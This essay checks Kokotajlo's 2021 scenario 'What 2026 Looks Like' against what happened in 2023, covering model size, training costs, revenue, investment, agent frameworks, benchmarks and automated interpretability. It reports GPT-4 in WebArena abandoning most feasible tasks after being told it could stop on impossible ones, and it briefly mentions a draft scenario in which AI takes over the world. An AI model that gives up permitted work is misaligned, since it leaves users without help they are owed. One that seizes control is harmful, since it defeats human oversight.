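# Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like": the predictions for 2023 and how they held up

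## What did Kokotajlo write about 2023, and how did he arrive at it?

*What 2026 looks like* is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo published on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is written in the present tense and goes year by year from 2022 to 2026. The five paragraphs on 2023 cover the size and price of the largest AI models, the revenue and investment they would attract, the excitement around them, the products people would build on them, the mood among researchers worried about AI, and the prospects of self-driving cars.

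When he wrote the story, Kokotajlo had left a doctorate in philosophy and was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the long-run dangers of advanced AI. He later joined OpenAI as a governance researcher, in 2022, according to TIME.

The technology available to Kokotajlo was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network, and it learned to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of writing. A user supplied some text, called a prompt, and the model returned a continuation. Developers could steer it by putting a few worked examples into the prompt. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using the model by March of that year. One summarised customer surveys, another answered questions from a news archive, and a third wrote dialogue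 for a character in a virtual-reality film. But an ordinary reader of LessWrong could not open a web page and start chatting with the model. Access to the developer service had a waiting list, which OpenAI (2021) removed only in November, and the company reviewed applications before they went into production.

### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo called his piece a vignette, meaning a concrete scenario written in chronological order rather than a list of events with probabilities. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and asked what would follow in 2023, then assumed both and went on to 2024. He tried not to have an ending in mind, and complained that most stories are written backwards from a conclusion the author has already chosen.

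Because of this procedure, every claim in the 2023 section rests on the 2022 section having come true. In Kokotajlo's 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have gigantic multimodal transformers (GPT-type networks trained on text, images and perhaps audio), and people pay to talk to chatbots built from them. In a later comment under the post, he admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those available to the public by then. His 2023 therefore starts slightly ahead of the real one.

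He wrote the piece for an online workshop on 25 and 26 June 2021, which he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. According to the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, participants write plausible future histories, read each other's, criticise the parts that seem implausible, then revise and repeat. For example, a participant might ask whether the US government would have stepped in by that point in the story. In AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the process continues until complaints about realism subside. Kokotajlo wrote the first half of his story during the workshop and the second half, which he found harder, afterwards. The 2023 paragraphs come early, so they probably date from the workshop.

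Kokotajlo wrote a story because he thought serious discussion of AI's future stayed too abstract. People argued about accelerating economic growth, or about whether one AI project or many would dominate, without saying what any given year would look like. Writing out an example can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. He also wanted to improve on the "tales of doom" by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which people found helpful but which contained no dates, durations or numbers. And he quoted another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to write a trajectory specific enough to give world output in every year, and who admitted he couldn't write a consistent one himself except for a very sudden takeoff.

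Much of a story this detailed will be wrong. Kokotajlo said that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" and that he expected "the actual world to diverge quickly" from his account. If a section makes twelve independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, nine or ten of them come true on average, but the chance that all twelve do is 0.8 to the twelfth power, about 7 per cent. Kokotajlo's claims are not independent (large models, high revenue and hype tend to arrive together), so they are more likely to all come true, or to mostly fail, than this calculation suggests. Even so, one wrong claim does little to discredit a story of this kind.

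He also challenged anyone who later held the divergence against his judgment to produce their own vignette from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is fair up to a point, since a critic with hindsight risks nothing and a vague forecast avoids errors that a detailed one cannot. But the challenge only compares one story with another, and individual predictions, such as whether a training run in 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, can be checked without a rival story.

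It is somewhat unclear how strongly Kokotajlo meant the story as a prediction. In the introduction he claimed only that he knew of no other trajectory "similarly detailed and clearly more plausible". His original title, which survives in his notice on LessWrong's sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum (kokotajlod, 2021), was bolder: *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. A story cannot strictly be a median, because its events can't be ranked on a single scale. He most likely meant that AI in the story advances at about the middle of the range of speeds he thought possible, which was fast. In the later comment he said that his median date for advanced AI when he wrote the story was something like 2029, and that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He thought many readers who expected a wait of twenty years or more had agreed with the story without noticing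 how fast its AI advanced.

### Where the content came from

Kokotajlo described his reasoning in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He started with the technology that existed and kept asking for "the obvious next step". A model that predicts text well can be trained further to produce good text, which makes it a chatbot. The chatbot can then learn to write at length before it answers, including making notes and searching the web. The next step is systems in which one model calls another and a third checks the work.

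Kokotajlo estimated model sizes by extending trend lines, drawing on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of how quickly computing for AI would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. In a note in the story's 2025 section, he says he expected both kinds of progress to be about 50 per cent faster than Cotra did in the near term, and companies to be a bit less willing to spend. The lower willingness to spend fits his picture of 2023, in which firms reach a very expensive model and then struggle to go beyond it.

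Asking for the next step gives an order of events, and a trend line gives a rough size, but neither helps much with exact dates. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the years. He was also recalling his reasoning almost five years later, and when Collier asked whether people were already working on multi-model arrangements in 2021, he could not remember. His adjustments to Cotra's numbers are firmer evidence of how he worked, because he wrote them down at the time.

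### Bureaucracies and the "smart buyer"

Several of the 2023 claims depend on prompt programming, which the story introduces in its section on 2022. Prompt programming means writing code in which some of the steps are instructions in ordinary language. A prompt programming function sends text to a large trained model and returns whatever the model writes. In a footnote, Kokotajlo defined a *bureaucracy* as code that involves several such functions. He chose the word because the program combines many small neural-network tasks into a larger structure, much as a government office combines its junior employees' tasks. He told Collier that it is basically the same concept as what people now call agent frameworks, meaning software that lets a model plan, call tools and feed its output back to itself.

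His example from the 2022 section is an assistant that can shop. The user types "Buy me a USB stick", and the assistant searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. Kokotajlo gave only that outline, but it is easy to fill in:

1. The outer program sends the command to the model and asks which of its skills the command calls for. The model replies with "smart buyer".
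2. The program starts the smart buyer, which is a small bureaucracy of its own. Its first function asks the model to turn the request into a search query, and ordinary code runs the search.
3. A second function gives the model the search results and asks for the price and rating of each product.
4. A third gives it that table and asks which product to choose.
5. Ordinary code places the order, and the outer program reports back to the user.

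The nesting makes this a bureaucracy in his sense. The outer program can call the smart buyer without specifying how it works, and it could just as well call a "web dev" skill that builds a personal website from the user's files. Such a program can fail because each step uses the previous step's output without checking it. If the model misreads a price in step 3, the program buys the wrong stick. In the story, the bureaucracies of 2022 "aren't really that useful yet". Part of the dream is that a working app would produce data for training better models.

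### The claims about 2023

Kokotajlo edited the post after he published it, and only the edited version survives. The additions he marked as edits are in brackets, and none are in the section on 2023. In one, in the section on 2022, he reports learning the day after publication that the Chinese chatbot market was already worth $420 million a year and had ten million active users.

Split into separate claims, the five paragraphs on 2023 come to this:

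1. The largest multimodal transformers have grown to about half a trillion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and GPT-3 has 175 billion.
2. Training one of these models costs "hundreds of millions of dollars".
3. The training takes "a whole year".
4. It uses up "a significant fraction of the chip output of NVIDIA etc."
5. Going much bigger looks hard, though many clever people are working on it.
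6. The hype is "insane". Everyone is discussing whether the models have common sense, bitter essays argue that they do not, and people believe that AI assistants and companions are about to arrive.
7. Revenue is high enough to pay back the cost of training "within a year or so".
8. Startups are building many new apps out of the models and prompt programming libraries, and venture capital is pouring in.
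9. Most of these apps do not work yet. Some do, which is enough to keep the others trying.
10. People who work on the risks of AI have shorter timelines, meaning that they expect transformative AI sooner. Almost half of them think that "some sort of point-of-no-return" will probably come by 2030, partly because of new arguments and partly because talking to the chatbots is uncanny.
11. The same community starts a big project to build an AI system that automates interpretability, the work of finding out what happens inside a neural network.
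12. Self-driving cars and drone delivery "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". Most people blame the methods of the day, which they think cannot cope with the complexity of the real world. A minority of "true believers" hold that the same methods would work in a network a hundred or so times larger, or in one free to crash a hundred thousand times while it learned. Nobody can afford to try either, so the argument goes unsettled.

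A footnote limits the first of these predictions to dense parameters, meaning those of a model that uses all its parameters on every input. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters at a time, and Kokotajlo noted that counting all of them would give a much higher total. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

Other claims are less definite. The cost in claim 2 probably means the cost of the final training run alone, without staff salaries or failed experiments, but Kokotajlo did not say so. For claim 7, he cited an estimate of GPT-3's revenue in a footnote, but did not say whether the money must also cover the cost of running the service. He also did not specify whether he meant revenue collected over a year or annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue times twelve and is higher for a growing firm.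 Claim 10 gives a fraction of a group that has no membership list. Claim 12 is about how the prospects seem, so a few robot taxis in one city would not be enough to show whether it was right.

Later summaries have loosened some of the wording, usually in ways that make the predictions easier to confirm. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a much longer scenario written by the same year-by-year method, credits Kokotajlo with having predicted "$100 million training runs", and Collier writes "$100 million-plus". The original says hundreds of millions, which ordinarily means at least $200 million, so a $100 million run would match the summaries but fall short of the prediction by half or more. Collier also says Kokotajlo predicted that revenue would cover the cost of training in 2023 itself, but Kokotajlo had allowed "a year or so".

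Predictions for other years also tend to be misattributed to 2023. In the interview, Kokotajlo himself mentioned "trillions of parameters" while discussing that year, but the phrase comes from the 2025 section. The word "bureaucracies" appears in the sections on 2022, 2024 and later years, but not in the 2023 section, which mentions only apps that use models and prompt programming libraries. The 2024 section describes some of the bureaucracies writing notes to themselves, losing track of what they were doing and ending in gibberish.

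Kokotajlo gave no figure for computing in 2023, but a rough one can be inferred from his section on 2024. He wrote that the most computing anyone has spent on a single training run by then is something like 5×10^25 FLOP, or fifty trillion trillion arithmetic operations. He also wrote that nothing "substantially bigger" appears in 2024, so the largest models of his 2023 cannot have used much less.

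## Were the 2023 models as large and costly as predicted, and did the money follow?

The computing figure implied by the story was close. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train. Its estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, is 5.0×10^25, exactly Kokotajlo's ceiling for 2024. The exact match is luck, because Epoch labels both estimates low-precision and based the one for Gemini Ultra partly on the model's test scores. When Epoch tried that method on models whose computing it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Still, Kokotajlo had the right order of magnitude more than two years ahead.

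His other numbers are harder to check because the companies disclosed so little. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer that accepts images as well as text, but omits its size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. An OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2023) that the model was bigger than its predecessor and was trained on more data. Google's paper, *Gemini* (2023), describes "a large fleet" of the company's own TPUv4 chips in several data centres, but gives no total number of chips. Nearly everything else comes from outside estimates and leaks.

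### Half a trillion parameters

The most detailed account of GPT-4 comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. The free part of its report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), puts the model above one trillion parameters and describes it as sparse, a category that includes mixture-of-experts designs. The paid part leaked within a day. According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the leaked text gives the model about 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 "experts" of about 111 billion each, two of which process any given piece of text. According to another summary, *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, the model uses about 280 billion parameters to produce each word or part of a word.

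GPT-4 was either more than three times the predicted size or a little over half of it, depending on which parameters one counts. Kokotajlo's footnote doesn't resolve this, because it covers only dense models and GPT-4 apparently isn't one.

The compute needed for training depends more on the number of parameters in use. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). With 280 billion parameters in use and the leak's 13 trillion tokens, that gives 2.2×10^25 FLOP, which matches the leak's own compute figure. The leaked numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong.

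Google's PaLM, a dense, text-only model from April 2022, had already reached the predicted size, with 540 billion parameters. Dense models more or less stopped growing after that because, according to Patel and Wong, larger ones would run too slowly. A computer has to load every parameter of a dense model from memory to produce each token, and even a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's best chips at the time, could not run a trillion-parameter model fast enough for live conversation. They put the practical limit at around 300 billion parameters. Kokotajlo was right that dense models would be hard to enlarge much beyond half a trillion parameters, but the cost of running them was as much an obstacle as the cost of training them.

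Some readers who commented on the story in 2021 thought half a trillion parameters was too low. Kokotajlo replied that better data and fine-tuning would matter more than size. The commenters were right about total parameters, but his reply has also held up. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 300 billion tokens. If the leak is accurate, GPT-4 used 1.6 times as many parameters per token and trained on more than forty times as much text, so nearly all of the roughly seventyfold increase in computing went into data.

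The largest models were also multimodal, as predicted, though GPT-4 may have been trained on images only at a late stage. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI added a separate vision component to the text model and trained that component on about 2 trillion more tokens.

### What one training run cost

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the only official figure for GPT-4. At an MIT event in April 2023, somebody asked him whether training had cost $100 million, and he said it had cost more, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He didn't say how much more, or whether that included staff and experiments.

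Outside estimates range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because they measure different things. Some measure what it would have cost to rent the chips. The leak assumes about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, or somewhat under 60 million chip-hours. A repost of the text, *GPT-4 Tokens*, shows that the leak's $63 million estimate assumes a price of about $1 per chip-hour. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2024 used published cloud prices and estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, according to Voronoi's *Google’s Gemini Ultra Cost $191M to Develop*.

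Renting overstates the cost to a company that owns its chips or gets them at a special rate. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore started from the purchase price and charged the run only for the value that the hardware lost while it was in use. For GPT-4, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The chips, servers and networking cost about $800 million to buy.
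2. Hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips appear. By the time OpenAI began the run, in about May 2022, A100s had been available for well over a year and a half, so the cluster was worth something like $450 million.
3. Over a run of three months or so it lost another 8 per cent, a little under $40 million. Electricity brings the total to about $40 million.

The same method gives only $30 million for Gemini Ultra, even though it used more than twice as much computing, because Google makes its own chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU costs Google about $5,000, whereas an A100 sold for $12,500 or more. A customer renting the same TPUs would pay Google's markup, so Gemini Ultra is much the more expensive of the two by the rental method.

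| What the estimate counts | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware's loss of value during the final run, plus energy | $40 million | $30 million |
| Rental at about $1 per chip-hour | $63 million | no estimate |
| Rental at published cloud prices | $78 million | $191 million |
| Altman's remark (scope unstated) | over $100 million | no estimate |
| Buying all the hardware | $800 million | plotted on a chart, no figure stated |

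Kokotajlo predicted training costs of "hundreds of millions of dollars", which implies at least $200 million. Gemini Ultra comes close to that at rental prices. GPT-4's final run probably cost less than half as much, and only a generous reading of Altman's statement would bring it to $200 million. Cottier and colleagues think their estimates for models trained on ordinary graphics chips could be too low by a factor of up to four, but that would still put GPT-4 at $160 million at most.

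The prediction looks somewhat better if the cost of experiments and staff is included. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. Hardware made up between 47 and 64 per cent of development costs across the four models they examined, so the total for GPT-4 would be between about $140 million and $190 million. Altman may have had this total in mind. Only the purchase price of the cluster is clearly in the hundreds of millions, and OpenAI could reuse the cluster.

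### A whole year, and a significant fraction of the chips

Kokotajlo's prediction that the models would take a year to train was wrong. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, repeat the figure of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4. A year-long run would also have been uneconomic, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later and trains for less time on better equipment can overtake one who started earlier. Epoch AI calculates that, for this reason, runs longer than about nine months aren't worth it, and expects the longest runs to reach that limit only around 2027. About ten months did pass between the start of GPT-4's training run and its release, but that includes the six months or so that OpenAI spent on fine-tuning and safety work after the run finished in August 2022.

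Training GPT-4 took a small part of Nvidia's output. The run used about 20,000 A100s according to Patel and Nishball, or 25,000 according to the earlier leak. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 2.6 million data-centre graphics chips in 2022, so GPT-4's share would be just under 1 per cent. That count includes many cheaper chips, so money is arguably a better measure. At $12,500 each, 25,000 A100s come to about $310 million, or 2 per cent of the $15 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in during the financial year ending in January 2023. Counting the whole $800 million cluster raises the share to 5 per cent, which is too high because some of that money went to other suppliers. The chips belonged to Microsoft's cloud service, and the run occupied them for only about three months.

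Gemini Ultra used none of Nvidia's chips. Outside estimates put the number of Google TPUs it used at about 57,000 to 77,000, a much larger share of a supply that was much smaller than Nvidia's. Kokotajlo wrote "NVIDIA etc.", so his prediction wasn't limited to Nvidia's chips.

The sentence in *What 2026 looks like* is about training the biggest models, and for that a few per cent is hardly "a significant fraction". The claim holds up much better if it is read as covering all large models together, including the chips that serve them to users. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled over the following year, to $47.5 billion, mainly because of demand for this kind of AI.

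### Did it prove hard to go bigger?

For about a year and a half, companies did not train substantially bigger models. In April 2023 Altman said that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways (Fortune, 2023). VentureBeat suspected that the cost and scarcity of chips explained the remark. In June 2024 Patel and Nishball observed that every model released since GPT-4 had used roughly the same amount of computing, around 2×10^25 FLOP or a small multiple of it. OpenAI had more chips by then but had mostly spent them on smaller models that were cheaper to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Kokotajlo's prediction for 2024, that companies would refine their models and train nothing "substantially bigger", fairly describes this period.

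The delay had engineering causes. According to Patel and Nishball, a cluster of 100,000 H100s requires more than $4 billion of servers, about 150 megawatts of power, and software that copes with constant breakdowns. No single data-centre building could supply that much power at the time. Even if each network link failed only once in five years on average, a new cluster of that size would run for about 26 minutes before the first failure interrupted the job. Once it worked, though, the cluster could in theory repeat GPT-4's training in four days.

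The companies did build such clusters. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for its successor, Grok 4, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP, ten times as much as Gemini Ultra and more than twenty times as much as GPT-4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

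So the difficulty was real but temporary. By the strict count, final training runs did not reach the hundreds of millions of dollars Kokotajlo predicted for 2023 until 2025 and 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to show that the most expensive run known by July 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's, or roughly $400 million on the $40 million estimate for GPT-4.

Companies were also no longer spending only on larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it clearly better than smaller rivals. Other companies had put much of their computing power into experiments to find better training methods.

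### Did revenue pay for the training?

The prediction was right by a wide margin if revenue is compared with the cost of the final training run alone. Collier puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2023 at more than $2 billion, and in January 2026 Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, also gave $2 billion for that year. At that rate, OpenAI was taking in about $167 million a month by December, which is more than any of the estimates above for GPT-4's final run.

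OpenAI's revenue for all of 2023 was much lower than $2 billion, because its monthly revenue was very small at the start of the year. Its 2022 revenue was about $28 million, according to press reports, or between $2 million and $3 million a month. If monthly revenue then rose to $167 million, the 2023 total would be about $500 million with the same percentage increase each month, or about $1 billion with the same dollar increase each month. Either total would have paid for GPT-4's final training run several times over, and for its whole development at least twice.

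But revenue also has to pay for running the models. Patel and Wong estimated that serving a model to its users costs several times as much as training it. The Information reported that OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022, and the New York Times reported that it expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Its revenue was covering the cost of its old training runs, but it was spending far more on new ones, on staff and on answering users' questions. Kokotajlo wrote only that revenue would "recoup training costs", so these losses don't refute him, but they do mean that his claim was easier to satisfy than it sounds. The claim can't be tested for Google, which did not report Gemini's revenue.

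Kokotajlo's prediction of high revenue held up better than his reason for it. In a footnote, he relied on an estimate by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that GPT-3 was earning $120 million a year, about 20 times what it had cost to train. The training cost is about right, since the cloud company Lambda put it at more than $4.6 million, according to Fortune (2024). But the revenue estimate was too high. OpenAI's total revenue for 2022 was less than a quarter of $120 million, even though the company was selling other products by then, and its 2021 revenue was presumably lower.

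Such a number could come from multiplying GPT-3's output by its list price. In March 2021 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. At the highest list price, 6 cents per thousand tokens, that would bring in about $130 million a year. But many customers used smaller, cheaper versions of the model, and some of the use was probably free or discounted.

The correct conclusion rested largely on a wrong figure. If GPT-3 had already been earning $120 million, revenue would have needed to grow less than twofold to cover a $200 million training run. From the true starting point, it had to grow at least sevenfold. It actually grew roughly twenty or thirty times because of ChatGPT, and the training run also cost less than predicted. The part of the premise that holds up is the weaker point that GPT-3 probably earned more than it cost to train, which was still useful to notice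 in 2021.

### Did venture capital pour in?

Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other media) rose sharply in 2023, while investment in most other things fell. The *AI Index* for 2024 put private investment in generative AI at about $25 billion, eight or nine times the amount for 2022, and the 2025 edition implies nearly $29 billion. Private investment in AI of all kinds fell from about $103 billion to $96 billion, according to the 2024 edition. Venture capital investment as a whole fell 38 per cent worldwide, to about $285 billion, according to Crunchbase, a company that tracks startup funding.

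A few deals account for much of the rise. Crunchbase, which defines AI more narrowly than Stanford does, found that AI startups raised close to $50 billion in 2023, about 9 per cent more than the year before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, which all train their own large models, raised about $18 billion of this. The remaining AI startups therefore raised about $32 billion, well below the $46 billion the whole sector raised in 2022. The largest commitment, a reported $10 billion for OpenAI, came from Microsoft, which is not a venture-capital firm and also supplies OpenAI's computing power.

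Kokotajlo predicted "tons of VC money flowing into new startups" in the same sentence that described people building apps on top of the models. A lot of money did go into generative AI in 2023, against the trend in the rest of the market. But a large part of it came from technology companies and went to the firms that train the models, so the boom in app startups was smaller than the totals suggest.

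## Did the hype and the half-working apps arrive, and did opinion shift?

The investment boom of 2023 followed a surge of public attention. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. Collins Dictionary named "AI" its word of the year. The Pew Research Center found in August 2023 that 33 per cent of Americans had heard a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent the previous December. But Pew also found that only 18 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The hype in the technology industry and the press could fairly be called "insane", but the word fits the general public less well.

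In a 2021 comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected the hype to grow as more people came across the technology, though he said he was guessing. His reason was a good one, because ChatGPT, unlike GPT-3, was later free to anyone with an account.

He also foresaw an argument over whether the models had common sense. In March 2023 Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. In one test they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. The researchers worked for OpenAI's largest investor, and outsiders could not repeat their tests exactly because the tests used an unreleased version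 of the model.

Two weeks earlier, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors had argued the opposite in the New York Times. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* holds that a system trained to predict text can describe what happens but can't explain it, whereas a person can understand that gravity makes an apple fall and work out what would happen without it. The essay concludes that one can only "laugh or cry" at the popularity of such systems, which fits Kokotajlo's prediction of "bitter thinkpieces". That prediction wasn't hard to make, though, because critics had written similar essays about GPT-3 in 2020.

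People did think assistants were close. In November 2023 Bill Gates wrote that within five years users would no longer need different apps for different tasks, and would just tell their device what they wanted.

### From prompt libraries to AutoGPT

Kokotajlo's "prompt programming libraries" correspond most closely to LangChain, which Harrison Chase released in October 2022. It provides code for filling in a prompt, sending it to a model, and passing the reply on to the next prompt or to a tool such as a search engine. The date fits Kokotajlo's story, in which the first such libraries appear in 2022.

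His bureaucracies (programs that join several prompted model calls) became famous in the spring of 2023, with AutoGPT and BabyAGI. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, is the simpler program. It keeps a to-do list and uses three prompts: one to carry out the task at the top, one to add new tasks in light of the result, and one to put the list back in order. AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, works roughly like this:

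1. The user gives the agent a role and a few goals, such as finding the best-reviewed headphones under $100 and saving a report on them.
2. The program writes a prompt containing the goals, a record of what has happened so far, and a list of commands (search the web, open a page, write a file, run some code).
3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan, and one command.
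4. Ordinary code carries out the command, normally after the user approves it. If the command opens a web page, the program sends the text of the page to a model with a different prompt, asking for a summary.
5. The program adds the result to the record and goes back to step 2, until the model chooses the command that ends the job.

AutoGPT fits Kokotajlo's definition because steps 3 and 4 make separate model calls with separate prompts, and ordinary code connects them. It is more ambitious than a "smart buyer" whose programmer has fixed the order of the steps. In AutoGPT the model picks every next step, so one program can attempt almost any task but can also go wrong in many more ways.

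Errors carry over from step to step, as in the smart buyer, because the record in step 5 contains the model's own output. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the agent never notices a mistake, it gets through ten steps without an error 60 per cent of the time and thirty steps only 21 per cent of the time.

Other developers divided the work among several agents. MetaGPT, from August 2023, imitates a software company, with separately prompted models acting as product manager, architect and engineer, each handing documents to the next. This closely resembles the government office behind Kokotajlo's term "bureaucracy". The framework *AutoGen* (2023), from the same month, includes an example in which an assistant agent decides what to do on a web page and an executor agent does it. This separation lets a developer reuse the assistant for other tasks.

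### Did the apps work?

In June 2023, Yang, Yue and He wrote in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* that it was still unclear how well AutoGPT handled real-world decisions, partly because nobody had built benchmarks for it. Three benchmarks from the second half of the year give a better idea.

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are simple but tedious for a person and whose answers should not appear in plain text online. One of them asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. The person who wrote that question needed eight steps and eight minutes to answer it. Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps, Level 2 questions between five and ten, and Level 3 questions any number. One of the authors worked for AutoGPT, so the benchmark was hardly a hostile one. These are the percentages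 of correct answers:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

AutoGPT scored about 5 per cent overall, hardly better than the 4 per cent GPT-4 scored without tools. It was also slower than the human annotators, averaging 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question to their 6.8. GPT-4 did best with plugins (add-ons for browsing, reading files or calculating), but the researchers chose the plugins by hand for each question, which is part of the agent's job.

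The scores also allow a rough check on how errors build up. If mistakes simply compound, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. For GPT-4 with plugins, that predicts 9.2 per cent at Level 2, close to the actual 9.7. AutoGPT did worse than this predicts (0.4 per cent instead of 2.1). People did better (92 per cent instead of 88), presumably because they notice their mistakes and go back. The levels are only loosely defined, and harder questions also need more kinds of tools, so the close fit for GPT-4 may be partly luck.

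*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the test nearest to Kokotajlo's shopping assistant. It has 812 tasks set on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a shop's management pages. The agent receives a text outline of the page, with a number for each button and link. It reasons in writing and then issues a command such as "click [1582]". Scoring depends mostly on whether the agent achieved the goal, by whatever route. The best agent, which used GPT-4, succeeded on 14.41 per cent of the tasks. Five computer science students who tried a sample of 170 tasks succeeded on 78.24 per cent of them.

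Some of the failures came from a single line in the instructions. When the prompt told the agent to stop if a task was impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9 per cent of the feasible ones. Removing that line raised its overall score from 11.70 to 14.41 per cent. GPT-4 was also inconsistent across versions of the same task, which the researchers made by changing the details. Of the 61 task types on which the GPT models had at least some success, GPT-4 completed every version of only four. An app this inconsistent can look very good in a demonstration and still be useless to a customer.

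*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the report and some of the project's files, and has to write a change to the code that passes the project's tests. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent. There is no human score, but programmers had already solved every problem. The models wrote a single answer and couldn't run the code, so they were not working as agents. A simple search program chose the files they saw, and it often missed the ones that needed changing. Even when given exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8 per cent.

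Researchers choose benchmarks that are hard for current models, so these results don't measure the failure rate of the average app in 2023. But they show that general-purpose agents, the products people expected the most from, mostly failed at tasks humans could do.

Simpler products worked, especially those that left a person in charge. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, had more than a million paying users by October 2023, according to Microsoft. ChatGPT's data-analysis mode could write and run short programs. In an example from Mialon and colleagues, it read a fast-food chain's spreadsheet and correctly totalled the food sales, excluding drinks. Kokotajlo's claim that most of the apps "don't actually work yet", but that enough do to encourage the rest, describes 2023 well.

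Agents have improved greatly since then. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8 per cent of GAIA's public questions. As of December 2026, the best agents can often finish programming jobs that would take a professional a full day.

### A project to automate interpretability

Kokotajlo expected the people worried about AI risk to start a big project to automate interpretability, because "poring over neuron visualizations is boring" and takes a lot of time. In May 2023 OpenAI published a study with much the same motive, since researchers had been inspecting neurons by hand, which is impractical for networks with tens of billions of parameters. A neuron is a single unit of the network that produces a number, its activation, for each token of text.

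The study, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the three steps:

1. *Explain.* GPT-4 receives passages on which the neuron was most active, with the activation for each token, and writes a short description such as "days of the week".
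2. *Simulate.* A second model, also GPT-4, receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activations on other text.
3. *Score.* The program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons. Most explanations scored poorly, and a little over half a per cent of the neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's. Scores fell sharply when the researchers tried the method on larger models, which are the ones people most need to understand.

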